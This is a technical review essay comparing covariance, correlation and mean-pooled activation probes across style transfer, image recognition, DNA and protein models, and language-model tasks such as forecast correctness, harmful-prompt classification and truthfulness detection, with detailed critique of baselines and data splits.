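People may believe that Gram matrices discard an image's content because they judge content by eye. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) tested VGG-16 on ordinary images and on versions resynthesised from their Gram matrices. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the resynthesised images much harder to recognise. People rely on an object's overall shape, which resynthesis scrambles, but the network can classify images from local features. Looking at the scrambled images is therefore a poor way to check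 what a classifier could still extract from the matrix. A similar problem arises with language-model probes that use only relations among activations.

### Matching matrices as matching distributions

It was unclear why Gram matrices should capture style until *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treated the activation vector at each position as a sample from a distribution. The paper showed that matching Gram matrices minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two such distributions.

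To compute this distance, one applies a function φ to every vector, averages the results within each set, and takes the squared distance between the two averages. Only inner products φ(x)·φ(y) are needed, and these are called the kernel. For the quadratic kernel (x·y)², φ(x) is the list of all products x_i x_j, so its average is the second-moment matrix. If x and x′ range over one image's vectors, and y and y′ over the other's, then

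Σ_ij (M_ij − M′_ij)² = avg (x·x′)² + avg (y·y′)² − 2 avg (x·y)².

The left side is the style loss, up to a constant. Texts A and B from the previous section give 1/4 + 1/8 − 2 · 1/8 = 1/8. With the linear kernel x·y, φ leaves each vector unchanged and the distance compares only the means, so it is 0 for A and B.

*Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that the quadratic kernel cannot distinguish a set of activation vectors from the same set with every sign reversed, because the products are unchanged. Two sets with opposite means can therefore have the same second-moment matrix. This cannot happen in the original VGG-19, whose activations are never negative. Style transfer works much worse in a version of the network that standardises each channel to a mean of zero, and the paper gives this ambiguity as a likely reason. Activations in language models can also be negative,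 so a probe on the second-moment matrix alone could miss a difference that a linear probe on the mean would find. This is a reason to give a second-order probe the mean as well.

### Style from means and variances

Li and colleagues then tried other distances. The linear kernel, which matches only the average of each channel, gave results of comparable visual quality, though at the higher layers it produced thick strokes while the quadratic kernel produced finer textures. Matching each channel's mean and standard deviation also worked. They concluded that second-order interaction "is not a must for style transfer". Gatys and colleagues had seen a hint of this two years earlier, when they produced what they called "interesting textures" from 1,024 channel averages, compared with about 177,000 distinct entries in the Gram matrices of the same layers.

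Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, turned the idea into a fast method. For a channel with activations x in the photograph and y in the painting, they compute

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over positions. If a channel has activations of 1 and 3 in the photograph, and a mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2 in the painting, the new activations are 3 and 7. A second network, the decoder, converts the adjusted activations into an image. For a small image this took 0.018 seconds, against about 14 seconds for the original method. The quality was competitive on many images and slightly worse on some. Training the decoder to match Gram matrices gave similar results, though Huang and Belongie thought that aligning correlations might still improve the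 output.

This weakens the case that style depends on the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix. Shifting and rescaling each channel separately does not change the correlations between channels, so at the layer where the adjustment happens, the correlation matrix is still the photograph's. The painting contributes only means and variances, but the decoded image takes on much of the painting's style.

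A variance is a second-order statistic, so only the linear-kernel result suggests that style transfer can work without second-order statistics. Even that result is ambiguous, because Li and colleagues matched means at five layers. A channel at a higher layer can respond to a combination of lower channels, just as one neuron computed the co-occurrence that distinguishes text A from text B. Matching that channel's mean then constrains how the lower channels vary together. Most of these comparisons also rely on people's visual judgement.

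### Second-order pooling in image recognition

Many object recognition networks end by averaging each channel over positions (mean pooling). Lin, RoyChowdhury and Maji (2015), in *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition*, averaged products of channels instead. They reached 84.1% accuracy at distinguishing 200 bird species, compared with 70.4% for an unmodified VGG-16. This is not a direct comparison with mean pooling, because VGG-16 ends in large fully connected layers.

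*Deep CNNs Meet Global Covariance Pooling* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) directly compares covariance pooling with the average pooling that ResNets use. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each network mislabelled.

| Network | Average pooling | Covariance pooling | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.24 | 24.52 | 5.72 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.70 | 22.89 | 3.81 |
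| ResNet-50 | 24.70 | 22.14 | 2.56 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.60 | 21.21 | 2.39 |

The covariance versions have over 30 million extra parameters, but these don't explain the gain. A compressed covariance version of ResNet-50 with 32 million parameters had an error of 22.33%, while ResNet-152 with average pooling and 60 million parameters had an error of 23.0%. The covariance networks also keep a finer grid of positions at the end, which requires more computation. They still did better when Wang and colleagues made the same change to networks without covariance pooling.

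The gain is smaller in deeper networks, even as a share of the original error. That fits the later-layer objection from the previous section but doesn't prove it, because the networks also differ in other ways.

Much of the benefit depends on how the covariance matrix is processed. In AlexNet, an older network, replacing the original final stage with a plain covariance matrix reduced the error from 41.52% to 40.41%. Taking the matrix's square root, which replaces each eigenvalue with its square root, reduced it to 38.51%. Adding the channel means made almost no difference (38.48%).

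The square root helps because the final layer has fewer than 200 positions from which to estimate the covariances of 256 or more channels. With so little data, the largest eigenvalues come out too large and the smallest too small. Taking square roots brings them closer together. Eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, for example, become 10 and 0.1, so their ratio falls from 10,000 to 100. A logarithm overcorrects, turning 50 into 3.9 and 0.001 into −6.9, which gives the less important direction the larger absolute value. A network that used logarithms had an error of 42.16%, slightly worse than AlexNet without covariance pooling.

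Short answers from language models have the same shortage of data, so a probe on the raw covariance matrix may understate what second-order statistics can do. But a probe on its square root or on the correlation matrix needs a baseline with a nonlinear step after pooling.

The matrices are also highly redundant. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (2015) reduced about 250,000 products to 8,192 numbers. On the bird task, the error rose only from 19.90% to 20.50% with the network frozen, and the difference disappeared once the whole network was trained. *Efficient Codebook and Factorization for Second Order Representation Learning* (Jacob, Picard and colleagues, 2019) tested retrieval of product photographs. The nearest match showed the same product 63.8% of the time with average pooling and 65.9% with products of channels, but the products used 34 million parameters, compared with 1 million for average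 pooling. A low-rank version with 0.8 million parameters reached 65.0%, so over half of the gain needed no extra parameters.

These gains may not all come from extra information. *What Deep CNNs Benefit from Global Covariance Pooling* (2020) found that covariance pooling makes the training loss smoother and speeds up learning. Most of the networks above were also trained with the pooling in place, so their channels could adapt to it, whereas a probe uses a frozen model. The results from frozen networks in *Compact Bilinear Pooling* are a closer parallel. Products of channels beat the network's fully connected features by a large margin on bird classification, which depends on small differences in local detail.

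### Content leak

Style-transfer researchers use "content leak" in two senses. In *ArtFlow*, An, Huang and colleagues (2021) use it to mean that the output loses detail from the photograph. They ran each of three methods, including adaptive instance normalisation, 20 times in a row, using each output as the next input. By the end, hardly any detail of the photograph was recognisable, partly because the decoder reconstructs images imperfectly and the errors accumulate.

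More recent work usually uses "leak" to mean the opposite, that objects or layout from the style image appear in the output. *SafeStyle* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in image generators that take a text prompt and a style image. It paired 24 style images with ten prompts about unrelated subjects, and counted a leak when the output resembled the style image's subject more than the prompt's. An older method, IP-Adapter, leaked every time. InstantStyle, which is designed to suppress content, leaked in 36.4% of cases, and SafeStyle in 0.8%. This measure misses partial leaks, in which the prompt's subject still dominates. The score in *Less is More* (2025) measures how closely the output matches the name of the unwanted object, so it can register weaker leaks.

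Yang and colleagues also tried removing every direction associated with content. Leakage fell from 27.9% to 0.8%, but a measure of style similarity fell from 0.485 to 0.445, because some of those directions also carried style. Their full method keeps the shared directions and limits the strength of the style signal, which also gave 0.8% leakage but with a similarity of 0.474. *CLeaR* (2026) calls this trade-off the "leakage-degradation dilemma".

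SafeStyle uses image features rather than Gram matrices, so its leakage rates don't apply to the original method. The overlap still matters to anyone who wants to remove content from a probe's input, because this may also remove part of the behaviour being probed.

### Gram matrices in 2026

Gram matrices remain in use. *CoCoDiff* (2026) defines style with them in a modern image generator. *Gram-MMD* (2026) uses them to measure how realistic images are. In vision transformers, it averages products over image patches, which is the same calculation as the second-moment matrix of a text. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) instead uses the matrix of similarities between patches, and reports substantial gains from training models to match a stronger model's matrix. Other work uses Gram matrices to flag abnormal or backdoored inputs.

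Gram matrices match human perception of texture less closely than the early textures suggested. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) grouped 5,640 texture photographs by the similarity of their Gram matrices and compared the groups with 47 categories chosen by people, such as "striped" and "woven". Across 12 networks, the groups provided at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify a photograph's category. Networks that better predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition did not produce groups closer to the human categories.

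In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), 51 people picked the odd one out of three textures. Three vision transformers predicted the participants' performance better than VGG-19 did, even though each transformer was represented only by the average of its patch vectors, a first-order statistic.

The 2.7 bits measure only part of the information in a Gram matrix, because the grouping used no labels. On the same photographs, Wang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with covariance pooling to predict the category and reached 74.0% accuracy, against 62.9% for the ordinary network. So a trained classifier may detect a property in second-order statistics even when examples that share it do not have similar matrices overall.

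## Do covariance probes beat probes on averaged activations?

In the few direct comparisons, covariance probes have usually done at least as well as probes on averaged activations. The gain is clearest in models of DNA and proteins. In language models it is small, and the best kind of pooling varies from model to model. These comparisons rarely make clear whether covariance produced the gain, because a covariance probe usually has many more weights than a linear probe on the mean, it applies a nonlinear step to each token, and it can still use the mean.

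### How covariance pooling works

Thomas Dooms, Nicholas Wang and Michael Pearce of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, proposed covariance pooling in April 2026 for models trained on DNA. These models produce an activation vector for each nucleotide, or letter of DNA, but biologists often want a prediction about a whole gene, which can be hundreds to millions of letters long. Labels are scarce, since humans have only about 20,000 genes. Mean pooling helps because a probe on one averaged vector has few weights and is less likely to overfit. Covariance pooling is designed to keep more information than mean pooling without needing a weight for every pair of neurons.

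The method applies two learned matrices, L and R, with k columns each, to the activation matrix X. Multiplying X by L turns every activation vector into k weighted sums of its entries, and multiplying X by R gives another k sums. At each token, the method multiplies every sum from L by every sum from R. It then averages these products over the tokens, which gives the k × k matrix

E = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / T.

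A linear readout then turns E into a score. If labels are available, training adjusts L, R and the readout weights together.

In the smallest case, k is 1, L selects the first neuron and R selects the second. The earlier example had two four-token texts with the same mean. In text A, both neurons are active on the first token, so XL and XR are both (1, 0, 0, 0) and E is 1/4. In text B, the neurons are active on different tokens, so XL is (1, 0, 0, 0), XR is (0, 1, 0, 0) and E is 0.

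With 2,560 neurons and k = 64, the matrices L and R contain 327,680 weights in total and the readout has 4,096, while a linear probe on the mean has only 2,560. If V is the k × k matrix of readout weights and x is a token's activation vector, the score is the average of xᵀ(LVRᵀ)x over the tokens. A covariance probe therefore applies a quadratic probe of rank at most k to each token and averages the results.

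### Training without labels

L and R can also come from unlabelled sequences. In this version, E is a compressed copy of the second-moment matrix M. Multiplying back gives the reconstruction LERᵀ, and training minimises its distance from M,

‖LERᵀ − M‖_F,

where F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Researchers can then freeze L and R and train a probe on E for any task.

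For a single text, the best solution keeps the k eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. For example, a text with activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) has M = [5/3, 4/3; 4/3, 5/3]. With k = 1, the best choice for both L and R is the direction (1, 1), scaled to length one. E is then 3, and every entry of the reconstruction is 3/2. The mean contributes 2 of that 3, and the variance around it contributes 1. So the label-free version favours directions with large activations, and it may use much of its capacity to store the mean.

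Reconstructing M also takes less computation than reconstructing the similarities between tokens, which would require the token Gram matrix. For a gene of a million letters, that matrix has a trillion entries. XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so they have the same Frobenius norm. Goodfire uses this to argue that reconstructing the smaller matrix achieves practically the same thing, with computation proportional to the length of the sequence.

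### The mean is still in the matrix

Because Goodfire's method does not subtract the mean, a covariance probe can sometimes use the mean directly. Suppose the activations along some direction have nearly the same value c at every token. If one column of L selects that direction and one column of R holds the weights w of a linear probe, the average product is approximately c(w·μ), which is the linear probe's score multiplied by a constant. The covariance probe can then reproduce any linear probe on the mean, so with enough training data it should do at least as well as mean pooling, even if the covariances are useless.

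As a result, beating mean pooling does not show which part of M helped. Goodfire found that subtracting the mean brought no improvement, but this does not settle the question either. The centred version may have done equally well, in which case the covariances are sufficient, or it may have done worse, in which case the mean contributes something.

### Gene function and genomic tracks

Goodfire tested covariance pooling on NTv3, a DNA model, using two tasks. The first task was to predict the average signal of 39 genomic tracks, which are measurements along the genome such as how accessible the DNA is and where proteins bind to it. Covariance pooling improved R², the share of variation the probe explains, by 52.9% over mean pooling. The second task was to predict which of 763 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions, apply to a gene. Goodfire used the label-free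 version for this task and reported an 8.4% gain in AUROC.

These percentages are hard to interpret. If they are relative gains, as the wording suggests, 52.9% could mean a rise in R² from 0.10 to 0.15 or from 0.50 to 0.76. Goodfire describes the tests as small-scale sanity checks. The Gene Ontology result is somewhat more convincing because L and R could not overfit to labels they were never trained on. But both tests used mean pooling as their only baseline. A nonlinear token probe, or a probe on each neuron's variance alone, might have achieved the same gain.

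### Variants that cause disease

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* later applied the design to a probe that predicts whether a change to a person's DNA causes disease. The probe takes the difference between the DNA model Evo 2's activations on the original and altered sequences, then applies covariance pooling. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public database, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. *EVEE*, the accompanying preprint, reports the same two scores but gives the number of single-letter variants as 833,000.

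These results are excellent, but the baselines were other prediction tools, which use different models and inputs. The comparison suggests that Evo 2's activations are useful for the task. We can't tell from it how well a probe on the averaged activations would have done.

*MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by the Goodfire account ching-goodfire, compares covariance pooling with mean pooling directly. MAPS is a protein counterpart to the Evo 2 probe for DNA. It predicts whether replacing one amino acid in a protein is harmful, using activations from ESM-C, a protein language model. It subtracts the normal protein's activations from the altered protein's at each position, then keeps the 256 positions where the two sets of activations differ most in direction. On 9,841 variants from 60 genes, covariance pooling of these differences gave an AUROC of 0.9326, against 0.8820 for mean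 pooling of the same differences. No gene appeared in both the training and the test data. A similar gap appeared when the activations came from Evo 2.

This is the best evidence that covariance pooling can beat mean pooling by a useful margin. Subtracting the normal protein's activations from the altered protein's, instead of using the altered protein's alone, improved the AUROC by 0.0423, nearly as much as switching from mean to covariance pooling did. Two established tools, AlphaMissense and REVEL, still scored higher than any of the probes.

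The gap of 0.0506 is probably not due to chance. On a later test set of 581 proteins, ching-goodfire found that variants of the same protein tend to be easy or hard together, so a realistic 95% interval for one probe's AUROC is about 0.017 wide, twice the width originally recorded. The gap is three times that width, although an interval based on 60 genes would be wider. A bigger concern is that the original data have been deleted, so nobody can recheck the comparison on them. ching-goodfire's companion write-up, *MAPS*, notes that the published files include no run with mean pooling and says that the choice of covariance has "no published support" there. The inputs for the later test set are public, so other researchers could run the missing comparison.

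Even if the gap holds up, it may come from the size of the differences rather than from relations between neurons. Suppose a mutation raises a neuron's activation by 1 at one position and lowers it by 1 at another. The average difference is 0, the same as for a mutation that changes nothing, but the average squared difference is 1. A harmful mutation could therefore change activations at many positions but barely change the mean difference. MAPS leaves the differences unnormalised because their size is informative. A probe on each neuron's average squared difference, or on the sum of these averages across neurons, would show how much of the gain depends on the off-diagonal entries.

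The MAPS probe also takes a matrix square root after pooling, as the image networks did, and the published version has 344,450 parameters. A linear probe with two outputs on the mean activation would have about 5,100. So the probes being compared use the same model activations but differ in flexibility.

A flexible probe can also exploit shortcuts. The share of harmful variants differs so much between genes that a probe could do well by recognising the protein, so MAPS avoids putting related proteins on both sides of the split. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in melons. In *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation*, they adapted the Evo 2 probe to a plant DNA model and reached an AUROC of 0.748. When they separated the training and test variants into stretches of DNA that are not inherited together, the AUROC fell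 to about 0.51, no better than guessing.

Sun and colleagues attribute the earlier score to leakage between neighbouring variants and to positive examples that appeared in both datasets. Their labels were also poor, because they counted a variant as positive if it lay within 20,000 letters of one associated with fruit quality, and many such variants probably have no effect. The failure under the stricter split shows that a high score from a covariance probe means little unless the data are split carefully. It isn't evidence that mean pooling would have done better, because they had no simpler pooled baseline under that split.

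### Predicting whether a forecast is right

Sarfati and colleagues brought covariance pooling to language models in July 2026. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The prompt usually includes news articles, and the model reasons at length before it answers. Each probe predicts whether the answer will turn out correct.

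The probes covered all 756 combinations of 36 layers, three pooling methods (mean, attention and covariance) and seven points between the start and the end of the model's reasoning. The training data had one forecast per question, and the test data had ten forecasts for each of 302 questions. With k = 64, a covariance probe for a model of this width has over 500,000 weights, compared with about 8,000 for an attention probe.

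The probes ranked forecasts best at layers 18 to 24. Sarfati and colleagues say covariance and attention pooling ranked them about equally well, but they found the attention probes consistently overconfident. In their appendix, they call covariance pooling the strongest of the three methods, with its best result at layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. They show the full grid as heat maps, which make patterns easy to see but small differences hard to measure.

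The difference in ranking seems small, judging by two of the numbers they give. The covariance probe they deployed, at layer 21, had an AUROC of 0.756, and an attention probe they used in another experiment, at layer 20, had 0.747. With 302 questions, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.01 to 0.03, depending on how similar the ten forecasts for each question are. The 0.756 is also slightly optimistic, because they evaluated the whole grid on the test questions and cite the best cell as the reason for deploying a covariance probe.

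The deployed probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's own stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.758, but it was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the forecasts were right. Sarfati and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts. This expected calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. The model was often overconfident, and forecasts it gave a 93% chance were right only 70% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on two sets of questions from other news sources, although its error rose to 0.140 on one of them.

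Good calibration is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that covariance carries extra information. Anyone could improve the model's stated confidence by replacing each value with the actual success rate at that level (0.70 for 0.93, and 0.44 for 0.75). This would not change the ranking or use anything from the activations. The overconfident attention probes could be corrected the same way. Covariance pooling gave better probabilities without such a correction, but a fairer test of information would recalibrate every probe first, or compare AUROC alone.

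Much of the signal also seems to reflect the question rather than the forecast. Probes that used only the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten forecasts for a question share the same prompt, so these probes can estimate how likely the model is to get the question right but cannot distinguish good forecasts from bad ones on the same question. One obvious clue is whether the articles contain the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and about 30% when they did not.

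### Other models, other winners

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the forecasting test on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. They also trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B had solved a maths problem, using both the standard model and a version trained to state calibrated confidence. The table shows results for the main probe they report for each model. The last column gives the AUROC of the model's stated confidence in the forecasting rows, and of the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens in the maths rows.

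| Model and task | Pooling | Layer | Probe AUROC | AUROC without a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | Covariance | 21 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | Mean | 28 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | Attention | 18 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | Last token | 18 | 0.894 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibration training, maths | Last token | 21 | 0.929 | 0.865 |

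The most direct comparison with mean pooling is on GLM-4.7-Flash. A covariance probe at layer 26 had the highest AUROC, 0.790 compared with 0.768 for the mean probe, though Sarfati and colleagues chose the mean probe as the practical option. The gain of 0.022 is less than half the gain in the protein benchmark.

Besides pooling activations differently, the two probes used different layers, and the mean probe trained for up to 80 passes over the data while the covariance probe trained for at most three. In many of the test forecasts, the model had drafted its answer during its reasoning, where a probe could detect it. Only 423 of the 2,960 forecasts had no such draft and had a usable stated confidence. On those, the mean probe's lead over the stated confidence was 0.055, with a 95% interval that included zero. There is no corresponding figure for the covariance probe.

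These results give a modest reason to try covariance pooling on language models. They don't isolate the effect of covariance, because the comparison of three kinds of pooling included neither a centred version nor a nonlinear token probe of similar size, either of which could account for the 0.022.

### Quadratic probes on a single vector

Another way to use products of activations is to average the tokens first and multiply afterwards. Oldfield and colleagues call their version a truncated polynomial classifier. Its input is the mean vector z, and its score up to degree n is

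b + w·z + Σ_{m=2}^{n} Σ_{r=1}^{R} λ_r^(m) (u_r^(m)·z)^m.

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For each further degree m, the probe takes R weighted sums of the neurons, raises each to the power m, multiplies it by a coefficient λ, and adds the results. At degree two, this is a low-rank form of zᵀWz and needs about 344,000 weights for Gemma 3 27B when R = 64.

Oldfield and colleagues first fit a linear probe, freeze it, and train a quadratic term to improve its predictions. They then add each higher term in the same way, up to degree five. A monitor can compute the higher terms only when the linear probe's answer is unclear.

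These probes are second-order in the mean, but they don't capture how a text's tokens vary around it. The quadratic term is a linear readout of μμᵀ, which is M minus the covariance. It would be a good control for covariance pooling, because if a probe on μμᵀ did as well as one on M, including the covariance would not be improving the probe.

The closest numerical comparison between degree one and degree two is between the linear probe and the bilinear probe, which computes zᵀAᵀAz. The comparison is inexact because AᵀA cannot have negative eigenvalues and the formula has no separate linear term. In the harmful-prompt results given earlier, the bilinear probe beat the linear probe by an average of only 0.5 F1 points. On average, it tied with the small neural network, which had about four times as many parameters.

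This gain depends partly on the layer. The next table shows test-set F1 (%) for linear probes and fifth-degree polynomials at two layers of three models.

| Model | Layer | Linear | Polynomial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 84.62 | 84.78 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 83.18 | 84.48 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 84.84 | 85.23 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 84.10 | 84.94 | 0.84 |
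| Gemma 3 27B | 32 | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40 | 86.86 | 88.50 | 1.64 |

In every model, the polynomial helps more at the layer where the linear probe does worse. For the two Llama models, layer 12 is also where both kinds of probe scored highest on the validation data, so researchers who chose the layer by validation score would have found a gain of less than half a point. For Gemma, the linear probe at layer 32 beats the bilinear probe at layer 40, which scored 87.82. Perhaps the later layers still contain the information, but in a form that is harder to read linearly. These results are a reason to be cautious about any comparison that tests the linear probe at only one or two layers.

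The extra terms also partly fit patterns specific to the training data. On Qwen3 30B, the bilinear probe scored 1.3 points higher than the linear one on validation examples taken from the training set, but 0.7 points lower on the separate test set.

The polynomial did better when Oldfield and colleagues tested the Gemma probes on a different dataset. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, F1 was 46.3 for the linear probe, 53.0 for a small neural network and 57.7 for the fifth-degree polynomial. A different decision threshold can't explain this, because the polynomial caught more of the toxic prompts than the linear probe (82.2% against 78.7%) and flagged fewer of the harmless ones (8.0% against 12.5%). However, all three probes used layer 40, where the linear probe is at a disadvantage, and the result is for degree five rather than degree two.

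Quadratic probes let researchers calculate how much each pair of neurons contributed to a score. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the polynomial up to degree two gave a score of 18.11, which is a confident classification of "harmful". The most influential pairs contributed only about 0.005 each, so the probe does not rely on a few pairs. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations of neurons it uses have no obvious meaning to people.

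## Do correlations between neurons predict performance and truthfulness?

A probe can estimate how well a language model predicts a text far more accurately from correlations between neurons than from a single activation vector. Some evidence suggests that these correlations also help distinguish true answers from false ones. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Yu Zheng and colleagues, June 2025, revised January 2026) reports both results. A correlation matrix excludes the neurons' means and variances, so a probe on it cannot simply reuse the mean, as a covariance probe often can. It is unclear whether a nonlinear probe on each token would have done just as well.

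### How graph probing works

Zheng and colleagues call their method graph probing. For each text, they compute the correlation matrix of one layer's neurons across the text's tokens. They treat the matrix as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each correlation is the strength of a connection. The name comes from neuroscience, where researchers build similar graphs from correlated signals in different parts of the brain. Two neurons can be strongly connected in the graph without either affecting the other.

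The choice of neurons is also unusual, because GPT-2's 768 neurons per layer are the entries of the vector that one layer passes to the next. Rotating these vectors and adjusting the model's weights to match would change the correlations but hardly affect the output.

The probe takes the flattened matrix as input. The linear version computes a weighted sum of the correlations, and the nonlinear version is a small network with 32 hidden units. For GPT-2, the input has 768² = 589,824 entries, compared with 768 for a probe on one activation vector. The matrix is symmetric, so about half of the entries are duplicates, leaving 294,528 distinct pairs.

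For larger models, Zheng and colleagues use a graph neural network. It gives each neuron a learned vector and repeatedly combines the vectors of different neurons, weighted by their correlations. The number of parameters grows linearly with the number of neurons instead of quadratically.

### Perplexity, dates and places

The main experiment used about 10,000 web texts per model, each between 256 and 1,024 tokens long. The probes predicted the model's perplexity on each text (lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better). Other probes predicted the year of an artwork or the longitude and latitude of a place from texts about them. The table gives R² on test data.

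| Target | Model | Activations, linear | Activations, nonlinear | Correlations, linear | Correlations, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Perplexity | Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Date | GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Date | Pythia-160M | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
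| Date | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Place | GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Place | Pythia-160M | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Place | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Correlations improve predictions of perplexity much more than predictions of dates and places. When both probes are linear or both are nonlinear, correlations raise R² by 0.44 to 0.51 for perplexity, but only by 0.06 to 0.22 for dates and places. For places in GPT-2, a nonlinear probe on the average activations did slightly better than a linear probe on the correlations (0.573 against 0.569). The date and place results also show that correlations encode what a text is about, so a probe trained on them may be detecting content as well as structure.

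Most of the correlations are unnecessary for predicting perplexity. Discarding the weakest 90% made little difference, and probes using only the strongest 1% still had an R² above 0.6. For GPT-2, that 1% is about 2,900 pairs, nearly four times the number of values in an activation vector. The result also holds in larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, where probes on the strongest correlations reached an R² of up to 0.91.

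### What the activation probes lacked

Replacing the linear activation probe with a nonlinear one made almost no difference to perplexity prediction. This suggests that the activation vector lacks the information needed to predict perplexity better.

The linear correlation probe for GPT-2 has 590,000 weights and was trained on 8,308 texts, so it could easily memorise its training data, but memorisation would not produce an R² of 0.85 on 2,076 held-out texts. Zheng and colleagues list no separate validation set. If they used the test set to decide when to stop training, the scores may be slightly too high, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

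A more serious omission is a nonlinear probe that scores each token and then averages the scores. This baseline should be especially strong for perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model is well calibrated, its expected loss at each token equals the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The final layer's activation vector for that token determines those probabilities, so a nonlinear score of each token could predict perplexity well without using any correlations. This may be harder in the middle layers, where graph probing worked best, but the comparison would still be worth running.

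Zheng and colleagues also don't report the variance-only control described earlier, so it is unclear whether predicting perplexity requires correlations between neurons.

Text length could also have helped the correlation probes. Models usually predict later tokens better because they have more context, so longer texts tend to have lower perplexity. Chance correlations shrink with length, from about 0.06 in a text of 256 independent tokens to 0.03 in one of 1,024. The shuffling test described earlier would leave a correlation probe with little but these chance correlations, so the test would measure how much length contributes.

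### Does the signal come from the model or the text?

A result in an earlier version of the paper casts doubt on the idea that the correlations reflect how a trained model works. Zheng and colleagues applied graph probing to Pythia models at different stages of training and could already predict perplexity to a meaningful degree after eight steps. Average perplexity was then about 43,000 for the 160-million-parameter model and 29,000 for the 410-million-parameter model, compared with 21 and 14 at the end of training.

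They suggest that models may first form an informative pattern of correlations and then build their ability to predict text on it. A simpler explanation is that both the correlations and the perplexity depend on which tokens the text contains. A model that has barely begun training can't have learned much beyond which tokens are common, so texts full of rare tokens would have higher perplexity. The same tokens determine the activations. Predicting perplexity from token frequencies, as a control, would help separate these explanations.

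In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran the same texts through two models and trained probes to match the correlation matrices that came from the same text. The right match scored higher than a random other text 92% of the time for GPT-2 and Pythia, and 87% of the time for Pythia and Qwen2.5. They interpret this as evidence that different models develop similar organisation. It also means that a correlation matrix carries enough information about its text to usually distinguish it from a random other text, even across models with different architectures and training data.

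The matrices also vary with a text's subject. On questions from ten subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, a linear probe on correlations was on average 9.39% more accurate at identifying the subject than a probe on activations. However, the average matrices for any two subjects had a correlation above 0.9, so most of the pattern is common to all subjects. The matrices for maths, physics and engineering were especially similar, and the matrix for law differed more from them.

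### True and false answers

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Zheng and colleagues used 5,918 question-answer pairs and trained probes to predict whether each answer was true. Probes trained on correlations between neurons were up to 9.73 percentage points more accurate than the activation baselines.

This comparison is less convincing than the one for perplexity. The activation baselines use only the last token, while the correlations cover every token. The texts are also short. In a 30-token text, two unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.18 by chance, so much of the correlation matrix could be noise.

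The way the data were split could also explain some or all of the gain. Each question has about seven answers, and Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. If they split the answers 80:20 at random, nearly every test answer would have at least one other answer to the same question in the training data. Many answers in TruthfulQA are rewordings of one another, so a probe could classify a test answer by its resemblance to a training answer. A probe with hundreds of thousands of inputs may be better at this than one with a few hundred.

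*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) avoids this problem when selecting neurons for its own detector of false answers. It groups the data by fact, so phrasings of the same fact never fall on opposite sides of a split. The detector is first-order. It ranks neurons by how much their mean activation differs between questions the model answers correctly and those it answers incorrectly. It then feeds the selected neurons' values at the last prompt token, before the model answers, to a linear or small nonlinear probe.

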